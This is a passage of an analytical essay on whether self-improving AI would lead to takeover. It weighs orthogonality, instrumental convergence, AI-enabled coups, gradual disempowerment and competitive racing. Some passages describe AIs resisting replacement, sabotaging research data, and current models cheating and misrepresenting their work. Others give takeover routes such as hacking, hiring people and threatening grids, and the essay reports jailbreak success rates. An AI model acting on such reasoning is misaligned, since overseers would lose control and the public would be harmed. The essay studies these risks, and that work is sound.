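But these comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company on the verge of an intelligence explosion would have good reasons to keep its best system for its own research. The gaps also date from a period when progress was mostly human-paced. If research sped up tenfold at the threshold, a lead of six or seven months would amount to five years or more of progress at the earlier pace.

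Hardware spreads more slowly than software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A Chinese company that obtained a complete copy of the best American model would still have fewer chips to run it on. American companies buy from many of the same suppliers, so one of them is less likely to have an overwhelming hardware lead over the others.

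### Capability and power

The argument so far assumes that a big enough lead in intelligence brings power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a system can do in a test from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people have become powerful mostly through technology and institutions, not because human brains got better. People will also keep using technology, including AI, so a superintelligence wouldn't face unaided humans.

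In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, customers have to decide to buy it, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign the whole building around them instead of just replacing the steam engine. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

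A test at Epoch AI illustrates the difference between capability and usefulness. Its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether AI could take over their jobs. Mantell and Stewart's answer was "not yet". Epoch is a research organization whose employees know AI well and work mostly at computers, so it should be one of the easier workplaces to automate. The answer may soon change, though, because the models are improving quickly.

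Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI has little room to outperform people on some important tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Some forecasting error comes from randomness in the world, which greater intelligence cannot remove.

If small errors in a forecast double every day, as they might in a chaotic system, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days (2^10 ≈ 1,000). An AI that needed to plan each step of a takeover years in advance would probably fail.

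However, an AI might not need long-range forecasts. It could respond to events as they happened, as a sailor adjusts the sails to the wind, and it would have an advantage if it reacted faster than its opponents. Even if it forecast no better than the best humans, it could run as a million copies at once. It also wouldn't have to persuade people to act against their own interests if, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it could hire them for innocent-looking jobs. The limits to prediction make detailed takeover plans implausible, but they don't remove these advantages.

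### Where slow adoption offers less protection

Slow adoption is a poor defense against hacking, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The best result that April had been Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network. About eight months of progress separated the two results, while the leader in the three-month example ends up 30 months ahead.

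The network was simulated, however, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that AI can do this kind of work at the speed of software, but not how such a model would fare against defenders who noticed the intrusion, especially if they had an equally good model.

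Chan and colleagues think attack and defense could keep pace with each other in digital domains, since both can move at the speed of AI. That may be true of finding and fixing flaws, but the fixes still have to reach people's computers. In an October 2026 test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Delays like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe can therefore help the attacker, who can use a new capability at once while everyone else is still installing the fixes.

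Breaking into networks would not by itself let an AI run a country. An AI that controlled many computers could steal money, hire people, threaten to shut down power grids, or offer new technology to a government that cooperated. Each of these routes depends on people complying or being unable to disconnect the machines. Disconnecting them would be much harder if hospitals, banks and armies already relied on AI for everyday work, so slow adoption helps people keep control. How much power a given level of intelligence brings therefore depends partly on how much people have already delegated to AI.

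A growing lead could also provoke a response before it became decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who see one state pulling ahead might threaten or attack it, which could stop a takeover or start a war.

### People who seize power with AI

If AI systems do what they are told, a decisive advantage would belong to whoever gives the orders, not to the AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove the need for that cooperation.

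Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could spread through the government and the army before anyone discovered the loyalties. Or a few people, perhaps at the top of an AI company, could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking. An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more dangerous, because even a short period of it could be worth years of ordinary progress.

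This possibility shows that an intelligence explosion could produce a decisive strategic advantage without leading to an AI takeover, since a few people would still be in charge. It also shows that making AI obedient doesn't solve the whole problem, because a coup plotter would want an obedient system. A dictator who had handed the army and the police over to AI systems might later lose control of them, so a human coup could lead to an AI takeover.

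Giving more people access to the best models would make a coup harder but other abuses easier. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, though the researchers accept that defenders can benefit from the same model. Leaks, which Hanson welcomed as a check on any single winner, can also give thousands of people a dangerous tool.

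### Losing influence without an explosion

People might also lose control without an intelligence explosion, a decisive lead or a coup. Jan Kulveit and co-authors call this process gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of the same name. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI first replaces people in ordinary work and then in economic decisions. AI-generated material changes the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. AI largely runs the state, which is efficient but leaves little room for democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually nobody can reverse the change.

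Kulveit and co-authors argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from AI systems has less reason to care what citizens want, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore their citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each company that replaces a worker and each ministry that automates an office may have a good reason to do so.

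Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do most human jobs, but it doesn't require AI progress to accelerate. People could therefore lose control without an intelligence explosion. An explosion wouldn't be sufficient either, because the gains might spread, progress might soon level off, or the most powerful systems might do what people tell them. Whether the gradual process counts as takeover is less clear, since people would have agreed to most of the steps without wanting the result.

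Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account is too deterministic. It includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, and it depicts a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as a door that people open and then have to decide whether to walk through. He even expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

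This is a fair criticism of any claim that gradual disempowerment is bound to happen, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. In Jedlička's own example, the development of weapons from muzzle-loading guns onward, people made choices throughout and still ended up with weapons of mass destruction. Resistance also needs leverage, which Kulveit and co-authors expect people to lose. A general strike would paralyze a country in which AI did a tenth of the work, but if AI did nine-tenths, the government might be able to wait it out.

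## Whether self-improving systems would seek control

The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and co-authors describe could happen even if no AI system wanted power. Most takeover stories, however, assume that systems emerging from an intelligence explosion would try to take control. Bostrom uses the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to support this assumption when he argues that catastrophe is the default outcome.

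### What the two theses claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for both theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent system could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI that wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

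The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence that cares deeply about people as well as one whose goal is to count grains of sand. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people who defend this claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that hostile AI is likely. To show that hostile AI is likely, we need to know how real systems acquire their goals.

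The argument from convergence has a similar gap, because agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars might help with many of a person's ends, but trying to get it might not be worth the time and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for takeover requires what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

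Whether it makes sense for an AI to attempt a takeover depends on what it could get without one. Suppose a takeover would give it everything it wants and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it can get 90% of what it wants by working with people, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect cooperation to be worth far less than that, since people use resources and can build rival AIs. If cooperation is worth only 1% of what the AI wants, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they add that the prospect of a rival might lead even a young AI to act early.

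Self-improvement makes an attempt to take control more likely to succeed, so a system could behave well for years and then make that attempt without any change in its aims. But if a system objects to ruling people in the way that Thorstad objects to robbing banks, better odds won't lead it to try. We can't infer from either thesis, or from both together, which kind of system developers will build.

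### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two together establish the conclusion.

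Müller and Cannon then try using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, so a system that surpasses people in nearly every way should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, it's hard to see how a program for playing Go would become dangerous. The program would have to think about more than the game and realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system capable of those thoughts would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

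In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the system could have that thought and still have no reason to act on it. An AI that wants to maximize the number of paperclips might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would judge both goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts a new goal.

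Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they do, the true morality might not favor human survival. Bostrom has discussed a morality that would require an AI to convert human brains, along with everything else, into whatever matter produces the most pleasure.

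Häggström seems to be right that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. AI systems have to be good at AI research to cause an intelligence explosion, and good at things like planning and hacking to take over. Reflecting on one's goals also doesn't guarantee that they become good. Bales and colleagues point out that history has clear examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing that kind of moral change.

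Müller and Cannon's objection works better as a warning about the paperclip picture, in which an AI has a single fixed goal. People don't have one, and an AI that learned from human writing might not either. It could revise its goals after reflection. This is only partly reassuring, because a system with good aims might abandon them in the same way.

### How strong the tendency might be

Gallow tests instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favor seeking power, by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. No outcome is more likely than any other to appeal to Sia, and Sia always chooses the option with the best expected result. If the claim is true, Sia should tend to seek power even though we know nothing about what it wants.

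Gallow proves that when Sia compares any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear when there are more options or a series of decisions. Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain result may turn out to be exactly what Sia wants, whereas a gamble averages good results with bad ones, so it is less often the best. The effect can be small. In one example with three options, the chances that Sia chooses them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

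Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires leaves two outcomes open instead of one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be Sia's favorite, it has a two in three chance of keeping its desires.

For a similar reason, Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices. If it can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be its favorite, there is an 80% chance that it waits. But this preference can also lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it chooses again. If the game lasts up to ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to choose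 any of the plans, it will probably play.

Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. But Gallow also finds that when Sia has three options, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one, including disempowering humanity if that is among them. With ten options, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2%, though the actual chance could be much higher.

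Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected value and asks which options would be best for most goals. Power turns out to be a convergent goal, but often we can't say which option gives an agent more of it without knowing what the agent wants. For example, control of a bank might be more useful for some goals and control of a laboratory for others. This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could control practically everything, because it would have whatever its goal required. So the thesis is a better guide to an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

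Tarsney's result means that the fourth and fifth links are connected, because an intelligence explosion that put decisive power within a system's reach would also strengthen its reason to seize that power. But that reason still depends on what the system wants. Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's random desires are a poor model of real AI systems, since developers' intentions, training data and training methods all limit the goals a system is likely to have.

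### How training can produce the wrong aims

Training can go wrong when developers reward something slightly different from what they want. Bales and colleagues describe a case in which developers wanted an AI to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The AI steered the boat in circles to collect more points instead of winning the race.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which is called goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

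Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they would lead to an attempted takeover. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but wouldn't endanger anyone. The standard examples also involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

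He makes a good point that a modern language model is unlikely to misread an instruction by taking it too literally. But the conversation with GPT-4o tests what the model will say, and a system can give the right answer about ethics without acting on it, so training has to produce the motive to act ethically as well as the knowledge of what is ethical.

### What self-improvement does to aims

During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would increasingly choose the data and design the training that determine their successors' aims. Anthropic worries that rare flaws could compound. For example, if each new generation had a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that all its successors inherit, the chance that a flaw had entered the line after 20 generations would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). If those generations took months instead of decades, people would have much less time to find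 the flaw, and might by then have lost some of the expertise needed to recognize it.

Better AI could also make each generation safer. If the chance of a new flaw starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the total risk stays below 2% however many generations follow. Anthropic tested whether AI can do useful safety research by asking a team of Claude agents how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem that is a small version of the one people would face with a superintelligence. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

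The method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules that made the result easy to check. A researcher trying to find out whether a model is hiding its aims has no known answers to check against, so AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

Self-improvement also won't necessarily correct bad aims. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would probably want to improve itself but deny that it would make the changes people would like. Häggström argues that an AI would usually protect its existing aims, good or bad. But it may not know how to protect them while building something more intelligent than itself, which might give it a reason not to build a successor.

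### Whether an AI would want to build its successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that if people should fear an AI they can't align, an AI should fear one too. Suppose developers reward a system for making paperclips and it learns to care about bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and learns to care about casting. The successor now threatens the older system, which wants the metal for bending. Copying the reward doesn't copy the goal, and the older system can't read its own goals in its network any better than its developers can.

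Salib's argument depends largely on the order in which AI systems learn to recognize this danger, improve AI, and align what they build. He thinks recognizing the danger is easiest, since most people can understand it, while few can improve advanced AI and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore know enough to refuse to build a successor before it could build one safely. Salib predicts that progress would pause at around human level, at least if the decision were up to the AIs, and that people would get a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, a system could improve itself at once, but then people should be able to solve alignment too.

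So far, AI systems have not refused to work on their successors. They do a growing share of that research, even though they can explain the danger a successor could pose to them. Salib's argument applies to systems that have goals of their own, see a successor as a threat and are able to refuse. Today's models may not meet those conditions, and developers who want faster progress have good reason to avoid building models that do.

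An AI might also find safer ways to improve, such as running on faster chips or copying itself without retraining. Salib replies that better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would notice, and that copies could become rivals. Copies will compete for metal if each wants to maximize the amount that *it* bends, but not if they only care about the total amount bent.

Building a successor can be worthwhile for an AI even if the successor might not share its goals. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that doesn't share its goals. A 30% chance of building a successor that does share them may be much better than doing nothing. A rival AI could create the same pressure, although Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code or predict what their own copies would do.

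Salib also suggests that AIs might corrupt research data or damage hardware to stop people from building better AI. This would slow an intelligence explosion, but the AIs would take control of AI research against people's wishes. Salib's argument therefore weakens the third link more than the fifth.

### How current models behave

Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. What a system does with real tools is better evidence of its aims than how it answers hypothetical questions. But a system may break rules because it puts too much weight on finishing a task, which is different from seeking lasting control.

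Anthropic calls misalignment in today's models rare. It also reports that its staff had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often over the year to mid-2026. Another copy of Claude judged that it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. These figures are encouraging evidence that the models do what people ask, but they mostly measure competence, which could also improve in a model with bad aims.

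According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that current models were low-risk but put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Those views are compatible if most of the danger comes from later systems. A model with almost no chance of taking over has little reason to try, even if it would like to, so its good behavior is only limited evidence of how a much more capable successor would act.

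### Whether intelligence settles the matter

Häggström, drawing on a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as it reflects on them. If orthogonality is true, the goals could settle almost anywhere in that space. If moral truth compels every sufficiently intelligent agent, the goals of all such agents settle at the same point. There might also be a limited number of points where goals can settle, with the system's initial goals determining which one it reaches.

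Intelligence alone would make an attempted takeover inevitable only if every path to greater intelligence led to goals that require control over people, and none of these arguments establishes that. Whether a system would seek control depends mainly on the aims that training produces and whether they survive self-improvement, and also on what the system could gain by seizing power. Developers can influence all of these, but they can't yet reliably check a model's aims before letting it work on the next one.

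## Whether competition makes self-improving AI unavoidable

A developer that can't check a model's aims can still choose not to let it work on the next one. If every developer has that choice, the intelligence explosion argument can show at most that takeover would follow if people let AI systems keep building their successors. Companies are letting AI do AI research in 2026, but they might stop. To show that takeover is inevitable, one would also have to show that they couldn't stop, or that somebody else would always carry on, and the reason usually given is competition.

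### The case that nobody can stop

Vinge claimed that a ban would only let someone else build superhuman AI first, because of the competitive advantage it offers in business, war and even art. He also argued that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the more dangerous design. That argument holds only where safety reduces ability. Customers also pay for reliability, and few want AI agents that break into other companies. But a company in a race has a reason to drop safeguards that slow its research, such as having people check every step.

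The political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how competition could make self-improving AI unavoidable even if nobody wanted that. Groups can ignore a new technology as long as their rivals do, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Opponents of technological determinism say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He had named this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism" in 2015.

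Research on international politics gives some support to the claim that competition makes self-improving AI unavoidable. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. But if the pressure to adopt varies with the level of competition, easing a rivalry should slow adoption. Their argument is also about countries adopting technology from abroad, whereas a halt to self-improving AI would have to stop whoever builds it first.

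*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest statement of the case. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. All three writers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They don't base it on an intelligence explosion, though, and Besiroglu and Erdil helped produce the estimate for computer chess that put the returns to research effort below 1.

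As evidence, Barnett and colleagues point out that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. When the Spanish reached Mexico, the Aztecs already had irrigation, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later.

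These examples show that no single inventor is necessary when many people are looking for the same thing. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. But no government had any reason to stop Hall and Héroult, so the examples don't show what would have happened if governments had been determined to stop them both. The comparison with the Aztecs also leaves out large differences. The Spanish had ships that could cross the Atlantic, which mattered much more than the fact that both peoples wove cotton. *No True Scotland* collects other cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged, and concludes that more paths were open to them than we tend to assume.

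Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is inevitable, not that takeover is. They welcome automation and expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Even if they are right that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", a takeover might depend on small differences, such as whether a reliable way to check a model's aims arrives a year before self-improving AI or a year after. Drago replies to them in *Technocalvinism* that people can influence which technologies come first, even if they can't choose freely among all possible ones.

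Dafoe's 2015 article suggests that determinists and those who emphasize social choice can both be right, depending on the scale. Competition may well eliminate societies that refuse a powerful technology over centuries and across continents, but individual decisions can matter enormously over a few years. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and no theory of military competition could have predicted that he would. If a handful of companies reach self-improving AI within a few years, their decisions are closer to Petrov's scale than to that of centuries of competition between societies.

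Kulveit also objects that the scale at which people can act together may change. Humanity is not very coordinated now, but a better-coordinated civilization could choose its path. Yet Jedlička criticizes Kulveit's own account of gradual disempowerment as too deterministic.

### Technologies that people held back

Competition doesn't always lead people to develop valuable technologies as fast as they can. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many that people delayed or avoided because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in genetic engineering organized a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on rules for resuming it. Hardly anyone has pursued human cloning, even without an explicit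 agreement between countries. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody is resisting them. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

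Grace offers the list as guesses, and some are weaker than others. It includes fracking, which now produces much of America's oil and gas. Barnett and colleagues also have a good answer to some of the other examples. They think restraint fails when a technology quickly gives its users an overwhelming economic or military advantage, as nuclear weapons did. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation.

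The strep A vaccine also fits this answer, because it would have saved many lives but would not have helped one country defeat another. Grace's examples therefore show that people can forgo great benefits, which is different from forgoing an advantage over a rival. But Barnett and colleagues need a way to identify overwhelming advantages in advance. If they conclude that any technology people held back wasn't advantageous enough, no example could count against their claim.

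Nuclear weapons are probably the best test of whether competition makes a technology unavoidable, and the result is mixed. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, so most governments can resist even a very large military advantage. Restraint by most countries counts as a success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but if the conditional claim is true, a single developer of self-improving AI could cause a takeover even if everyone else held back.

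Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts at restraint. Catholic monarchies couldn't control the printing press, Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and the United States gave up its restrictions on encryption within five years. In all three cases, the technology already existed and was fairly easy to copy. A leading AI model is also easy to copy once trained, but training it requires a huge number of scarce chips. Governments should therefore find it easier to prevent a new model than to contain one that already exists.

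### When racing pays

Grace argues that a superintelligence that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is worthless to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it. People might still build it by mistake. How much they expect to gain by racing depends on how dangerous they think it is.

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. If both wait until they can build the system safely, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If only one races, it wins the prize unless its system takes over, in which case both get nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, with the same risk of takeover. The table shows one developer's expected winnings in each case.

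| Risk that a rushed system takes over | Both wait | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

With a 20% risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both end up with 40 instead of the 50 they would get if both waited. Vinge and Dafoe have this situation in mind. With a 60% risk, a developer should race only if it thinks the other will, since otherwise it does better by waiting.

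A developer gains by breaking the truce only if the risk is below 50%. If the benefits were shared so that the loser of a safe race received 50 instead of nothing, waiting together would be worth 75 to each developer, and the threshold would fall to 25%.

The claim that self-improving AI will inevitably be built is therefore in tension with the claim that it will inevitably lead to takeover, because the more certain takeover is, the less anyone gains by building the AI. Takeover is unavoidable only if self-improving AI would lead to it and somebody able to build that AI believes it wouldn't or expects a rival to build it anyway.

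Competition could quite plausibly make self-improving AI unavoidable. Estimates of the danger range from Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and the least worried developer has the most reason to go ahead. If ten developers each had an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Even if most developers were persuaded to stop, a halt would still need a way to stop the rest.

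### How a belief in inevitability can come true

In the 60% case, two developers might race only because each expects the other to. Jedlička compares such situations to a bank run. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Each customer acts sensibly, given what the others are doing.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. AGI is AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They also argue that this belief depends on views about history that technical expertise can't settle. Anyone certain that AGI will transform society must also be certain that machines can be intelligent, that long-run patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep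 advancing exponentially.

People have misjudged growth patterns before. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Skeptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth follows an S-curve, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Vinge's prediction has held up better than Adams's. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and it could still arrive by then.

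Fisher and Severini published their paper in January 2025, and progress since then has made it much harder to doubt that machines can do intellectual work. But they were writing about whether AI will transform society, not whether it will take over. Their point about competition also doesn't depend on AGI being far away, since companies that think it is close have even more reason to race.

A belief in inevitability can also discourage governments from acting. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he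 said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the experts who testified, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause.

Blumenthal's prediction was correct, but he was one of the people who could have tried to prevent what he predicted. Leach concludes that talk of inevitability led senators to dismiss limits on AI development. Leach interprets what people said and doesn't measure any effect on legislation, so we can't tell whether the senators would have acted differently without that talk. Leach also finds a contradiction in the testimony of industry witnesses, who described AI as unstoppable but warned that strict rules would hold it back. Both could be true if strict American rules only moved the work to other countries, but anyone who argues this has to show that the work would move.

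In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who warn of extinction also narrow the options by treating the path of AI as fixed. They cite research that found a similar sense of inevitability in the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. MIRI's statement *The Problem* is one of the three texts they analyze, but their criticism doesn't fit MIRI very well. As they acknowledge, MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development.

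Dafoe would answer that people who are told they have more freedom than they do will waste their efforts on plans that competition defeats. That is a good reason to study where competitive pressure is weakest, but not to assume that it is irresistible.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic provides the best recent evidence of how a company behaves under this pressure, and it acted as Vinge and Dafoe would have predicted. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment not to train any model until it could guarantee adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals.

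In June, Anthropic called for a pause, provided that several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. We would expect this from a developer in the 60% case, which would gladly wait if the others did. But the offer carried little risk for Anthropic, because few people expected its rivals to accept. Nolan adds that the company had filed paperwork for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected it of seeking publicity.

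In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. Smaller-scale research continued.

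This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the competition argument, because a company in a very close race chose to wait without any promise from its rivals. However, the delay seems to have had little effect on overall AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect makes sense when one company delays one training run while its smaller experiments and its rivals' research continue.

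Kaplan's reasoning in February was mostly right about the effect of one company stopping alone, but it doesn't follow that a company has no choice. Each company can wait a little, and the benefit would be much larger if they all agreed to wait. Competition makes such an agreement difficult, but not necessarily impossible.

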